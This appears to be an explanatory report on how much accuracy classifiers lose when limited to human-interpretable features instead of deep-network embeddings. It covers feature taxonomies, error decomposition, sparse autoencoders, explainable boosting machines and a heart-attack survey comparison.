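# The accuracy cost of interpretable features when deep-network features discriminate better

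## What the restriction is and how its cost is measured

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several classes, such as a loan application to "will repay" or "will default", or a photograph to one of many bird species. It bases this decision on features, which are measured or computed properties of the input. Some features are things a person can name and look up, such as income, blood pressure or the shape of a beak. Others are numbers that a neural network learns to compute from many examples. These often separate the classes better, but they have no names. In credit, medicine and some scientific work, the people responsible for a decision may require the classifier to use only named features, which may cause it to make more mistakes.

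*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) helps explain why people might accept this loss of accuracy. It traces the demand for interpretability to a mismatch between what a test score measures and what people want from a deployed system. Accuracy on held-out data is easy to compute, but legality, fairness and good behaviour under changed conditions are hard to express as a quantity to maximise, so people ask to inspect the model instead.

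### Interpretable features and deep features

An interpretable feature is an input to the decision whose meaning the intended reader can state and check. Whether a feature qualifies depends on the reader, since a cardiologist can check things that a loan applicant can't. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, tried to define the term after working on machine-learning projects in child welfare, online education, cybersecurity, healthcare and satellite monitoring. They reviewed 106 papers that use the phrase or an equivalent and found that only 30 included any definition or measure. In seven of those 30, the term meant little more than that a human had chosen the feature, or might have.

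They propose a list of properties instead. A readable feature uses words the user already knows. A human-worded feature is also phrased as the user would phrase it, so "gender: male" rather than "gender is male: TRUE". An understandable feature refers to a real-world quantity that users can reason about, such as age; the logarithm of humidity may not qualify. A feature is meaningful if users have some reason to believe it bears on the outcome. Users can trace a trackable feature back to the raw data, and they can recompute a simulatable one from those data. The list also includes abstract concepts, which experts build from several measurements, such as "participation" from hours of video watched and homework attempts.

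A feature can be readable, understandable and meaningful without being useful for prediction, which Zytek and colleagues treat as a separate property. In their example, a model predicts a car's top speed. Horsepower is readable, understandable, meaningful and predictive. Rescaling it to suit the model keeps it predictive but makes it hard to understand. An engineered variable labelled "x12" may be predictive and in the format the model needs but have none of the properties a human reader wants, and much the same is true of the numbers inside a deep network.

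Their child-welfare project suggests that features can matter more than the type of model. The model was a simple linear regression with over 400 hand-made features, yet it still confused the staff who screened reports of possible child abuse, mostly because of the features. One expert could not see why two parents with missing dates of birth should lower a family's risk score. That feature is easy to understand and may well have been predictive, but it was not meaningful to the expert who had to use it.

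Zytek and colleagues developed the taxonomy from tabular data and set aside images and text as needing their own discussion. They also often accept translating features for the explanation while the model keeps using its own versions, which risks making the explanation less faithful. A transparency constraint, as this report uses the term, is stricter because it requires the deployed model to decide using only interpretable features, in a form a person can follow. Zytek and colleagues warn that forcing features to have the taxonomy's properties may reduce performance, because a model limited to what people find meaningful cannot pick up patterns nobody expected, but they do not measure the reduction.

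Deep features, also called an embedding, are the list of numbers that a trained neural network computes from an input, usually in its last layer before the output. The list commonly has hundreds or thousands of entries. Features are discriminative when a classifier can identify the correct class from them with few errors.

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained directly on an embedding. For each class, it multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds the results, then picks the class with the highest total. This arithmetic is no more complicated than a credit scorecard's, but the probe fails a transparency constraint because its inputs are anonymous. Lipton's decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation, which anonymous inputs rule out. A linear probe is a convenient unrestricted reference because it shows how useful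 the embedding is for classification while adding little complexity of its own.

Privileged information is data available for the training examples but not used by the deployed model. For example, a hospital might have scans of its past patients but want a rule that uses only a checklist. Distillation means training a student model on the class probabilities, or soft labels, that a teacher model outputs. A soft label of 70% sparrow and 25% finch contains more information than the label "sparrow" alone. If the teacher uses deep features and the student uses only interpretable ones, distillation is one way of using privileged information.

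### Two forms of the constraint

Some applications use features computed by an open rule. A debt ratio, for example, is debt divided by income, and anyone with both figures can recompute it. Lipton cites FICO, the American credit-scoring company, which reported training its credit models by logistic regression and gave interpretability as a reason. The inputs were features such as the average age of a person's accounts, the debt ratio and the number of late payments. An outsider with the records and the weights could follow every step in calculating such a score.

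This isn't possible with photographs, because nobody has a formula that turns pixels into "hooked beak". The usual substitute is a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts a score for each named concept and then predicts the class from those scores alone. The second step is legible, but the first is an opaque network. A reader can look at the picture and judge whether the "hooked beak" score looks right, but can't recompute it, so in the taxonomy above the score is readable but not simulatable.

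It would be a mistake to treat accuracy figures from the two settings as measuring the same thing. A debt ratio contains only what its definition puts there, whereas a concept score can carry class information beyond what the concept's name covers, which researchers call leakage. When it does, the constraint looks cheaper than it is. (A person can also record beak shape by eye. No formula governs that either, but a second person can check it, and a network has had no chance to slip anything else into the number.)

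A model with named inputs can still have a form that is hard to interpret. Lipton's strictest notion of transparency, simulatability, requires that a person be able to take the inputs and parameters and work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. By that standard, a linear model with thousands of named inputs can be less transparent than a small neural network.

### The accuracy cost and the recovered share

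Let U be the accuracy of the best unrestricted model and C the accuracy of the best model that meets the constraint under ordinary training, both on the same data. Then

accuracy cost = U − C.

Now suppose somebody trains the constrained model with extra help, for example with deep features as privileged information, and it reaches accuracy M. The deployed model still meets the constraint. The part of the cost that the method wins back is

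recovered share = (M − C) / (U − C).

With U at 90%, C at 80% and M at 83%, the cost is 10 percentage points and the recovered share is 0.3. The share is negative if the help lowers accuracy. It means very little when the cost is only about a point, because ordinary noise between training runs can then move it from 0 to 1. Studies of lending and medicine often report the area under the ROC curve (AUC) instead, which is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The same subtraction works for AUC, but the resulting cost is not equivalent to a cost in points of accuracy.

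Both formulas depend on who supplies U, because the "best unrestricted model" is in practice the best one somebody tried. If the reference is a linear probe on a mediocre network, the measured cost would have been larger with a stronger network.

The cost has three sources, and to separate them takes two more quantities. Let B be the accuracy of the best conceivable rule, of any complexity, that reads only the interpretable features. Let F be the accuracy of the best rule on those features that also has the permitted form, such as a short checklist or a weighted sum. Then

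U − C = (U − B) + (B − F) + (F − C).

U − B is information missing from the features. If the deciding clue is not in the table, no rule that reads the table can use it. (A badly trained reference model can push this term below zero, which is one more reason to care about U.)

B − F is the accuracy lost by restricting the model's form. Suppose there are two yes/no attributes, all four combinations are equally common, and the class is "yes" exactly when the attributes differ. A two-level decision tree classifies every case correctly, but a weighted sum with a cut-off gets at most three of the four combinations right, which is 75% accuracy. Requiring a weighted sum therefore lowers accuracy by 25 points, even though the features contain all the information needed.

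The last term, F − C, is the error that arises because training on finite data did not find the best rule of the permitted form. Privileged information can reduce only this term, because it changes how the learner searches among the permitted rules but not the inputs or the permitted form. The recovered share therefore cannot exceed (F − C) / (U − C). Published comparisons seldom report B or F, so it is usually unclear whether a low recovered share reflects a weak method or a low maximum.

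### Interpretability as a constraint on learning

The standard formal treatment is *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* by Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020). They leave interpretability undefined and assume only that someone can look at each classifier in a large set H and judge, independently of the training examples, whether it is interpretable. The classifiers judged interpretable form a subset of H. Requiring interpretability then means choosing the classifier with the fewest training errors from this subset instead of from all of H.

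For either set, the trained classifier's error rate is the sum of approximation error and estimation error. Approximation error is the error rate of the best classifier in the set. Estimation error is the additional error from picking a different classifier because the sample is limited. Moving to the interpretable subset can raise approximation error but can't lower it, because every classifier in the subset is also in the full set. The move can lower estimation error, because a smaller set offers fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the sample. The accuracy cost is the rise in approximation error minus the fall in estimation error.

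In an invented example, the best classifier in H errs 5% of the time and the best interpretable one 7%. Training on a small sample adds 6 points of estimation error for H and 2 for the smaller interpretable set. The totals are 11% and 9%, so the interpretable model is more accurate and the accuracy cost is −2 points. With far more data, the estimation error might shrink to 1 point and 0.3 points, giving totals of 6% and 7.3% and an accuracy cost of 1.3 points.

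To quantify "far more" data, Dziugaite and colleagues use a textbook bound on estimation error. The VC dimension V of a set of classifiers is the size of the largest collection of inputs that the set can label in every possible way. With m training examples, and with probability at least 1 − δ, estimation error is at most of order √((V + log(1/δ)) / m). Once m is much larger than the V of the full set H, estimation error is small for both sets and only the difference in approximation error is left. The cost is then zero if the interpretable subset contains a classifier as good as the best in H, and positive otherwise. The cost can be negative only if the sample is small relative to the capacity of H. Even then it may not be, because when H contains a nearly perfect classifier, the estimation error of H can shrink in proportion to 1/m instead of 1/√m, and the smaller set may lose its advantage.

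In practice, a negative accuracy cost is a sign that the unrestricted model overfitted and that the constraint acted as regularisation. The interpretable classifier was also in H, so the unrestricted search could have selected it, but another classifier performed better on the sample.

The paper also gives an example in which the constraint hurts because of computational limits. A person can read a rule over n yes/no attributes with the shape "this combination, or that one, or that one". But even when a low-error rule of this kind exists, finding it is intractable in general, assuming that the complexity classes RP and NP differ, as most computer scientists believe. Every such rule can be rewritten as one long "and" over triples of attributes, which a person can't read but an algorithm can learn in polynomial time. There are (2n)³ possible triples, or 64,000 for 20 attributes, and the bound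 on the number of examples needed grows with n³ instead of n.

This framework is useful, but it is theoretical, and its worst-case bounds don't estimate how much accuracy is lost on any particular dataset. It also groups U − B and B − F together as approximation error. That is awkward for features, because one gap is reduced by collecting another named attribute and the other by permitting a richer rule.

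Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, puts the same idea in terms of the set of all models whose loss is within some small margin of the best. Requiring interpretability reduces accuracy only if no model in that set is interpretable. Because models with nearly equal accuracy can differ widely in structure, he thinks it wrong to assume in advance that the reduction is substantial. That seems right, but the result depends on the margin, since a wide enough one would include an interpretable model however inaccurate it was. Fazelpour adds that a less accurate model need not lead to worse decisions by the people and institutions using it.

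### An example where no training method can help

Two classes are equally likely. A named attribute matches the class 80% of the time. An unnamed texture cue, which a deep network can detect, matches it 95% of the time. The attribute and the cue are independent given the class, and they can combine in four ways.

| Attribute | Texture cue | How often |
|---|---|---|
| matches the class | matches the class | 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% |
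| does not match | matches | 0.20 × 0.95 = 19% |
| matches | does not match | 0.80 × 0.05 = 4% |
| does not match | does not match | 0.20 × 0.05 = 1% |

A rule that uses only the attribute can be right at most 80% of the time. It has four options: always answer the first class (right 50% of the time), always answer the second (50%), follow the attribute (80%), or reverse it (20%).

The texture and the attribute disagree in 23 of every 100 cases. The texture is right in 19 of those and the attribute in 4, so the best rule for combining them always uses the texture's answer and is right 95% of the time. Including the attribute doesn't improve accuracy and only makes the answer more certain when the two cues agree.

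The accuracy cost is 15 percentage points, and the error rate is four times as high (20% against 5%). The whole difference comes from missing information, because a more flexible model can't extract more from one yes/no attribute, and with enough data there is no estimation error. Even if a teacher model uses the texture to produce excellent soft labels, a student trained on them is still limited to the same four options.

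When the sample is small, a better training method can reduce the cost a little. Suppose a learner has three labelled examples and picks whichever of "follow" and "reverse" gets more of them right. It picks "follow" with probability 0.896, and its expected accuracy is about 73.8%. Against a reference of 95%, the cost is 21.2 points, of which 6.2 are finite-data error. A perfect training method would therefore have a recovered share of 0.29. The texture cue can't help with examples that already have labels, because once the class is known, texture adds no information about the attribute. It could help by standing in for the label on unlabelled examples. Real embeddings are not usually independent of the named attributes in this way, so real cases can be more favourable, but the 80% ceiling applies to any method.

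### Who imposes the constraint

The law mostly requires reasons for decisions and does not restrict a model's inputs. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons that "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", as quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023). A 2022 circular from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) went further and, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022), ruled out complex algorithms that leave a lender unable to give such reasons. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew many guidance documents as of May 12, 2025, and America's Credit Unions'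 *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* mentions a circular on credit decisions by complex algorithms among them. The underlying duty to give reasons appears to stand, because it is not affected by the core changes that National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) lists in the April 2026 revision of Regulation B. In the EU, the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, concerned a woman whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives her a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. A complex formula alone does not meet that standard, but an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result may.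 Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides for clear and meaningful explanations of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, though when people can rely on it depends on the Act's staggered timetable. Neither the judgment nor Article 86 limits what a model may take as input. A strict transparency constraint is therefore usually the choice of a lender, a hospital or a research group. The American wording does encourage such a constraint, however, because a lender whose model scored the 417th number of an embedding would struggle to describe that factor to an applicant.

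## Why the numbers in a deep network's embedding are hard to name

ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, turns a photograph into an embedding of 2,048 numbers before it picks a class. To name one of these numbers is to describe what it measures, such as "number 417 is how hooked the beak is". The description is correct if a person can use it to predict roughly how high the number will be for ordinary photographs as well as striking ones. People have named some of the numbers this way, but not all of them. Some of the obstacles are accidents of training, while others are part of the reason the embedding separates the classes so well.

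### Training fixes the class scores, not the individual numbers

Training adjusts the network to make fewer errors on labelled photographs. Those errors depend only on the class scores, which the last layer computes from the embedding z as Wz, where each row of W holds one class's weights. Training therefore does not favour an embedding in which one number tracks beak shape over one in which no single number does, if the last layer can compute the same scores from both.

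Let A be any invertible matrix, meaning that a second matrix, A⁻¹, undoes the way A mixes the numbers. If we replace the embedding z with Az and the weights W with WA⁻¹, the scores stay the same, because WA⁻¹Az = Wz. A linear probe on Az can therefore make any predictions that a linear probe on z can.

Suppose an embedding has two numbers. The first measures how hooked the beak is, and the second measures how striped the wing is. Let A replace them with their sum and difference.

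| | Bird 1 | Bird 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original embedding (hook, stripes) | (2, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Hawk score: 3 × hook + 1 × stripes | 7 | 6 |
| Woodpecker score: 1 × hook + 4 × stripes | 6 | 13 |
| Mixed embedding (sum, difference) | (3, 1) | (4, −2) |
| Hawk score: 2 × sum + 1 × difference | 7 | 6 |
| Woodpecker score: 2.5 × sum − 1.5 × difference | 6 | 13 |

Both versions classify the first bird as a hawk and the second as a woodpecker, with identical scores, but nobody has a word for "hook plus stripes". Infinitely many matrices would keep the scores identical, but only those that merely reorder or rescale the two numbers keep them readable. Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) write in *Take 5* that one feature in a real network can refer to several aspects of an image, and that human concepts need not correspond to single features.

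The argument concerns what the last layer can use, but training doesn't treat all mixings quite equally. Many networks set negative values to zero one number at a time, and a penalty on large weights changes under most mixings. This gives the individual numbers some special status, which may be why a few of them respond to one recognisable thing. But neither effect favours things that people have words for.

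The original and mixed embeddings also stop being equivalent when the number of weights is limited. A class that depends on the hook alone needs one weight in the original embedding and two in the mixed one (½ on the sum and ½ on the difference). Several of the methods below rely on this difference to look for a version of the embedding in which few numbers matter at a time.

### More cues than numbers

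Mixing spreads each concept across many numbers and combines parts of many concepts in each number, which researchers call distributed coding. Distributed coding of this kind is accidental. If it were the only obstacle, applying the right matrix A⁻¹ would make the numbers readable again with no loss of accuracy, though that matrix may be hard to find.

In superposition, the embedding holds more features than it has numbers. Two numbers can hold three cues if the cues' directions in the plane are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for a hooked beak, (−0.5, 0.87) for a striped wing and (−0.5, −0.87) for a red crest. We can read a cue by multiplying each number in the embedding by the matching number in the cue's direction, adding the two products and counting a negative result as zero.

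A bird with only a hooked beak has the embedding (1, 0). The reading is 1 for the beak and −0.5 for each of the other cues. Negative readings count as zero, so the result is correct. A bird with a hooked beak and a striped wing has the embedding (0.5, 0.87), which gives readings of 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the two correct cues register at half strength. A bird with all three cues has the embedding (0, 0), the same as a bird with none. The scheme works as long as the cues seldom occur together.

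A 2 × 2 matrix can't give each of three cues its own number, so remixing can't undo superposition. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, cite evidence that individual units in a network often respond to several unrelated concepts, which suggests that real networks store information in superposition. Superposition contributes to accuracy because a two-number embedding with one cue per number would have to drop the crest. But the accuracy comes from the cues rather than their overlap, and a longer embedding could hold the same cues separately.

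### Cues that are missing from the list of names

A network can use any regularity in the pixels that predicts the class, whether or not people notice it. The regularity might be a fine texture in the plumage, the relative size of two patches of colour or the kind of background a species usually appears against. Cues like these make an embedding more discriminative than a list of named attributes. Removing them lowers accuracy, unless someone names them and adds them to the list.

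In *ELUDE*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured how well a list of labelled attributes explains a network's predictions. They trained a sparse linear model to predict the class the network chose for each image, right or wrong, using only the attributes that people had marked as present. The explained share is the fraction of new images for which the model and the network choose the same class. For two scene classifiers, they also computed a ceiling on this share by training a linear layer on the network's own embedding of the same images.

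For a ResNet-18 that classified scenes as indoor or outdoor, six attributes (sky, floor, tree, wall, building and ceiling) explained 95.7% of its predictions, out of an upper limit of 97.7%. With 16 groups of scenes, 29 attributes explained 46.2%, out of an upper limit of 78.0%. For a ResNet-18 that classified 200 bird species, the attributes explained 26.6%. They explained only 29.4% for a concept bottleneck model of the same birds, which is supposed to base its predictions on the attributes. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that this model's concept scores carry extra class information (leakage).

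These figures probably understate how much named attributes could explain. In the 16-group test, the attribute model never recovered seven of the groups, and Ramaswamy and colleagues think the unbalanced image collection may be partly responsible. The bird test used 60% of 5,794 images for training, or about 17 per species, which isn't much for a model with 112 attributes. A more complex rule than a weighted sum might also have done better.

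Some of the unexplained part could still be named. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added eight unlabelled directions from the embedding to the 16-group model, the explained share rose above 75%. Images that strongly activated such directions showed castle-like buildings in one case and bowling alleys in another, both of which have names that nobody had put on the list. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many of a network's cues are impossible to name. It does show that the listed concepts quickly became inadequate as the task became finer, and people would most like to use these networks for fine-grained tasks.

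### Using five features per class

Another approach reduces the number of features that people have to name. Norrenbrock and colleagues aimed for an average of five features per class, based on the claim in psychology that people can handle about seven aspects at once. They first trained a ResNet-50 with an extra loss term that pushes its features to respond to different places in the image. They then selected 50 of the 2,048 features and fitted a last layer with about five non-zero weights per class. Finally, they froze that layer and retrained the rest of the network. A second version kept all 2,048 features but still used about five per class.

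| Accuracy (%) | All 2,048 features | About 5 per class, chosen from 2,048 | About 5 per class, chosen from 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, 200 bird species | 86.6 | 86.5 | 84.0 |
| NABirds, 555 bird classes | 84.4 | 84.0 | 81.7 |
| Aircraft, 100 models | 91.4 | 91.1 | 90.1 |
| Stanford Cars, 196 models | 93.6 | 93.3 | 92.0 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 76.1 | 76.7 | 72.8 |

The retraining step matters a great deal. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, the same sparse layer on the original features reached only 62.2% with 2,048 features available and 44.8% with 50. The information was in the embedding, but not arranged so that five numbers at a time would suffice. Retraining rearranged it. (The ImageNet reference was an off-the-shelf network without the extra training that the sparse versions received, so its 0.6-point deficit is no evidence that sparsity helps.)

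It is practical to study each feature when there are fewer of them, and some could be named. Norrenbrock and colleagues compared each feature's average value on CUB images with and without a labelled attribute. One feature matched a needle-shaped bill and some matched colours, while others matched no attribute in particular.

The retrained network could in principle use the 50 features as an arbitrary code, in which a feature means only "one of these 23 species". There are 2,118,760 ways to choose five features from 50, far more than are needed to give every class its own combination, and the procedure has no term that penalises such a code. A model that used one would fail a transparency constraint for the same reason as a linear probe. The table therefore doesn't show that a readable model loses at most a few points of accuracy.

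### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder leaves the network as it is and rewrites the embedding as a much longer list, in which most entries are zero for any one image. In its basic form it computes

h = ReLU(Ez) and ẑ = Dh,

where ReLU sets negative values to zero, h is the long list and ẑ is an attempt to rebuild the embedding from it. Training picks the matrices E and D to minimise ‖ẑ − z‖² + λ × (the sum of the entries of h). The first term keeps the reconstruction close to the embedding, and the second pushes most entries to zero. Each column of D is the direction that one entry contributes to the embedding. In the three-cue example, h could have three entries and D's columns could be the three directions, so a sparse autoencoder can in principle separate cues that no invertible matrix can.

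Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, applied this to CLIP, a model that learns from captioned images to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. Because CLIP also embeds words, they could name the entries automatically. From the 20,000 most frequent English words, they gave each entry the one whose embedding was closest to the entry's direction. They then used a linear classifier to predict the class from the named entries.

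The measured loss of accuracy was small. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 73.3% for the linear probe to 72.9% with one version of CLIP, and from 80.2% to 79.5% with a stronger one. On Places365, a collection of scenes, the classifier matched the probe. The largest drop, from 70.3% to 67.5%, was on CIFAR-100, a set of very small images.

The loss in accuracy is almost guaranteed to be small if the autoencoder's reconstruction Dh is close to the embedding z. In that case (WD)h is close to Wz, so a linear classifier on the long list h can nearly reproduce the probe's scores. The names play no part in this calculation, so shuffling them among the entries wouldn't change the accuracy. Accuracy therefore measures how well the autoencoder preserved the embedding, not whether a person can read the result.

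In *CFM*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 entries on image patches so that each entry also has a location. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 78.9%, compared with 80.2% for the probe.

The problem is easier to see in tabular data, because the inputs already have names. In *XNNTAB*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) trained an ordinary network on a table, fitted a sparse autoencoder to its last hidden layer and connected the resulting entries directly to the output. To name an entry, they collected the training rows that activated it most strongly and searched for a short rule describing them, such as "under 20.5 years old and working at most 24.5 hours a week".

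The models' scores are macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each class and averages over classes. On the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, the plain network scored 0.796 and the readable version 0.795. The readable version was never more than 0.001 below the plain network on any of the seven datasets. But a plain network isn't always the best unrestricted model. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.815 on Adult. On Covertype, a dataset of forest types, it scored 0.942, compared with 0.878 for the readable version.

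The rules only partly describe the entries. Among the Adult entries that Elhadri and colleagues list, each rule covers between 24% and 82% of the rows that strongly activate its entry. The rule with the lowest coverage, for women aged 18.5 or less who work at most 24.5 hours a week, fits 236 of 978 rows. The model also predicts from each entry's numerical value, not from whether its rule is met, and entries for which the search found no rule still affect the prediction. With about 29 active entries per decision on Adult and 115 on Covertype, a reader who knew only the rules couldn't reproduce the model's output. Elhadri and colleagues call the model fully interpretable, but they also acknowledge that the rules are after the fact and incomplete, which seems more accurate.

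### Whether the names are correct

Researchers have named many directions, though, and people agree with the names. In a user study by Rao and colleagues, participants looked at the images that activated each entry most and judged whether the images had something in common and whether the entry's name fitted. The autoencoder's entries did clearly better than CLIP's raw numbers. Wittenmayer and colleagues had five people rate each of about 1,000 entries, and more than half were rated mostly or completely consistent. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) trains CLIP itself to be sparse and names each feature by the words that activate it most. For most features, these words agree with the top images.

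This evidence is real, but most of it concerns the images with an entry's highest values. Suppose an entry called "hooked beak" has the value 5 on 20 photographs of hooked beaks and 0.3 on 1,000 photographs with dark backgrounds. Someone who looks only at the top images will approve the name. But the beaks contribute 20 × 5 = 100 to the entry's total and the backgrounds contribute 1,000 × 0.3 = 300, so three quarters of what the entry adds to the class scores comes from dark backgrounds. If the hawk class has a weight of 2 on this entry, a dark background adds 0.6 to the hawk score, which is enough to change a close decision.

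Automatic naming also gives every entry a word, even when the best match is poor. When Rao and colleagues removed "bridge" from the vocabulary, the method renamed two bridge entries "prague" and "lisbon". In their user study, the entries whose directions were furthest from any word were also the least consistent, which suggests that some have no single meaning. Wittenmayer and colleagues asked people to describe entries in a word or two and found that the assigned names were closer to these descriptions than randomly drawn names were. This is a weak test, and they say the naming has room for improvement.

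Klotz and colleagues devised a harder test. They first looked for entries that switch on for the same images that people had labelled with a given attribute. They allowed up to three entries per attribute because autoencoders often split a concept. "Striped belly", for instance, may become one entry for stripes and another for bellies. They then used an image-editing model to change a single attribute, such as a bird's breast from solid to spotted, and checked whether the matching entries switched on or off accordingly. If an entry had matched the label only because spotted birds tend to share a background, the edit would leave it unchanged.

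Trained autoencoders partly passed this test, while untrained ones scored near zero. An existing measure of whether an entry has a single meaning gave similar scores to both, which casts doubt on results that rely on it. Matching the labels didn't guarantee the right response to an edit, however. For one common type of autoencoder on bird images, label matching improved as the list grew to 2,048 entries, but the response to edits peaked at a shorter length and then fell sharply. On everyday scenes, the correlation across autoencoders between the label-matching and edit-response scores was near zero when several entries could match a label and negative when only one could.

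All of the autoencoders also matched the attributes much less well than probes that Klotz and colleagues trained on the raw embedding to detect each attribute. So the embedding contained the information, and someone with labelled examples of an attribute could find a direction for it. But a transparency constraint requires starting from each entry the classifier uses and finding a correct name for it.

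Editing an image tests how the picture affects an entry in the embedding, but not how that entry affects the decision. For text models, *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) uses an audit to check whether the displayed evidence supports a name, and separate interventions to test whether the prediction depends on the entry. The paper separates the two because generated names can sound plausible even when the evidence is weak.

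Rao and colleagues ran an intervention of this sort on images. They trained a classifier to separate landbirds from waterbirds using photographs in which every landbird was on land and every waterbird on water, then tested it on photographs without that pattern. Keeping only the entries with bird-related names raised accuracy from 82.8% to 89.4%, and removing those entries lowered it to 60.8%. The names distinguished entries about birds from entries about backgrounds well enough that a user could have corrected the model by reading them. But the test doesn't show that an entry called "hooked beak" measures hooked beaks, because the result would be the same if every bird name were attached to the wrong part of the bird.

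## Credit and health tables, where the cost is small

A lender's table has columns such as income and number of late payments, and a health survey has columns such as age and smoking status. Unlike the numbers in an embedding, most of these columns have names before anyone trains a model. An interpretable model can use the same columns as an unrestricted one, so it doesn't lose accuracy from missing information. Any loss comes from the restriction on the model's form and the error from training on limited data.

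How much accuracy an interpretable model loses depends on which forms of model people will accept. Logistic regression gives each column a single weight, so its estimate of risk can only rise with age or only fall. If risk is high for both very thin and very heavy people, a single weight on body mass can't represent this pattern. Giving each column a curve instead of a weight lets the model fit the pattern while keeping the columns separate.

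### Explainable boosting machines

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a model of this kind. For a yes/no outcome with predicted probability p, its formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ).

Here β₀ is a baseline, fⱼ is the curve for column j, and fⱼₖ is a grid of values for columns j and k. The first sum runs over all columns, and the second runs over a limited list of pairs that the training algorithm selects. Logistic regression is the special case where every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs.

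An EBM starts training with a flat curve for each column. The algorithm fits a very small decision tree to the remaining errors using one column alone, adds a fraction of the tree's output to that column's curve, and moves to the next column. It cycles through the table many times, then finds the pairs of columns that would reduce the remaining error most and fits a grid for each pair. Gradient boosting, the method behind XGBoost, also adds up many trees, but each tree can combine several columns. In an EBM, all the trees for one column add up to a single curve, so a person can plot the whole model as a set of graphs.

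In an invented example, a small EBM estimates the chance that a survey respondent has had a heart attack.

| Term | This person | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | −3.2 |
| Age | 67 | +0.9 |
| Smoking | current smoker | +0.4 |
| General health | fair | +0.7 |
| Age and smoking together | 67, current smoker | −0.2 |
| Total | | −1.4 |

The probability is 1 / (1 + e^1.4), or about 20%. If the smoking curve gave −0.1 and the pair grid gave 0 for someone who had never smoked, the total would be −1.7 and the probability about 15%. This comparison describes the model exactly, but it doesn't predict what quitting would do, because the curves describe associations in the data.

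An EBM with 37 columns and a few dozen pairwise interactions is a long sum. A reader can check any term but would not want to work through all of them by hand, so the model meets Lipton's standard of decomposability more easily than his standard of simulatability.

The pair grids can handle the earlier example in which the class is "yes" exactly when two attributes differ. An EBM can still fail on rules that involve three columns at once. If the class is "yes" when an odd number of three yes/no attributes are present, a model with single and pairwise terms classifies at most seven of the eight combinations correctly. Whether an EBM loses accuracy on real tables depends on how much such rules matter in them.

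### A heart-attack survey

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, compared ten classifiers on answers from 442,067 people in a 2022 American health survey. The classifiers had to identify the 5.7% who reported ever being diagnosed with a heart attack. The ten included logistic regression, an EBM, three kinds of gradient boosting, a neural network and TabICL, a pretrained network that takes a whole training table as input and classifies new rows without further training.

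Target leakage here means that some columns are consequences of the outcome, which is a different problem from class information leaking into concept scores. A person who has had a heart attack is likely to have also had a chest scan and a diagnosis of heart disease. Columns that record these raise the score but don't help screen for undetected cases, so Bin Tareaf and colleagues removed two such columns for their main comparison.

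On the remaining 37 columns, the EBM and XGBoost both reached an AUC of 0.8430. The neural network scored 0.8432, CatBoost (another form of gradient boosting) 0.8439 and TabICL 0.8440. The EBM was therefore 0.0010 below the best model, a gap of about half the standard deviation of any one model's score across five random splits of the data.

| Columns available | Best opaque model | EBM | Logistic regression | Cost of the EBM |
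|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 39 | 0.8933 | 0.8927 | 0.8911 | 0.0006 |
| 37, main comparison | 0.8440 | 0.8430 | 0.8405 | 0.0010 |
| 15 that people can report themselves | 0.8224 | 0.8225 | 0.8192 | −0.0001 |
| 34, trained on 2022 and tested on 2023 | 0.8411 | 0.8395 | 0.8378 | 0.0016 |

Before running the comparison, Bin Tareaf and colleagues decided to treat a difference of less than 0.005 as unimportant. By that standard the EBM was no worse than any other model. But all ten models scored between 0.8395 and 0.8440 in the main comparison, so the margin is larger than the gap between the best and the worst, and even plain logistic regression counts as equivalent to the EBM. The result is good evidence that using a transparent model loses almost no accuracy on this survey. It is weak evidence for EBMs in particular, because the survey seems to contain few patterns that any kind of flexibility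 would help a model capture.

The choice of columns affected AUC far more than the choice of model. Removing the two leaking columns lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, 50 times the loss from using an EBM in the main comparison. Restricting the models to 15 self-reported columns lowered it by another 0.02. On these figures, a hospital would gain more from working out what to ask patients than from debating whether to allow gradient boosting.

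The EBM's readable form also let people see which terms involved sex. At a threshold meant to catch about 85% of cases, the EBM caught a smaller share of heart attacks in women than in men, by 12.8 percentage points on average. Sex has its own curve and pair grids, so the researchers could set those terms to zero. This reduced the gap only to 4.3 points, because other columns also carry information about sex. Adding separate baselines for men and women reduced it to 1.0. The gap was no easier to close in the EBM than in XGBoost, which started with the same gap. Separate thresholds for men and women reduced XGBoost's gap to 1.1 points without anyone reading the model.

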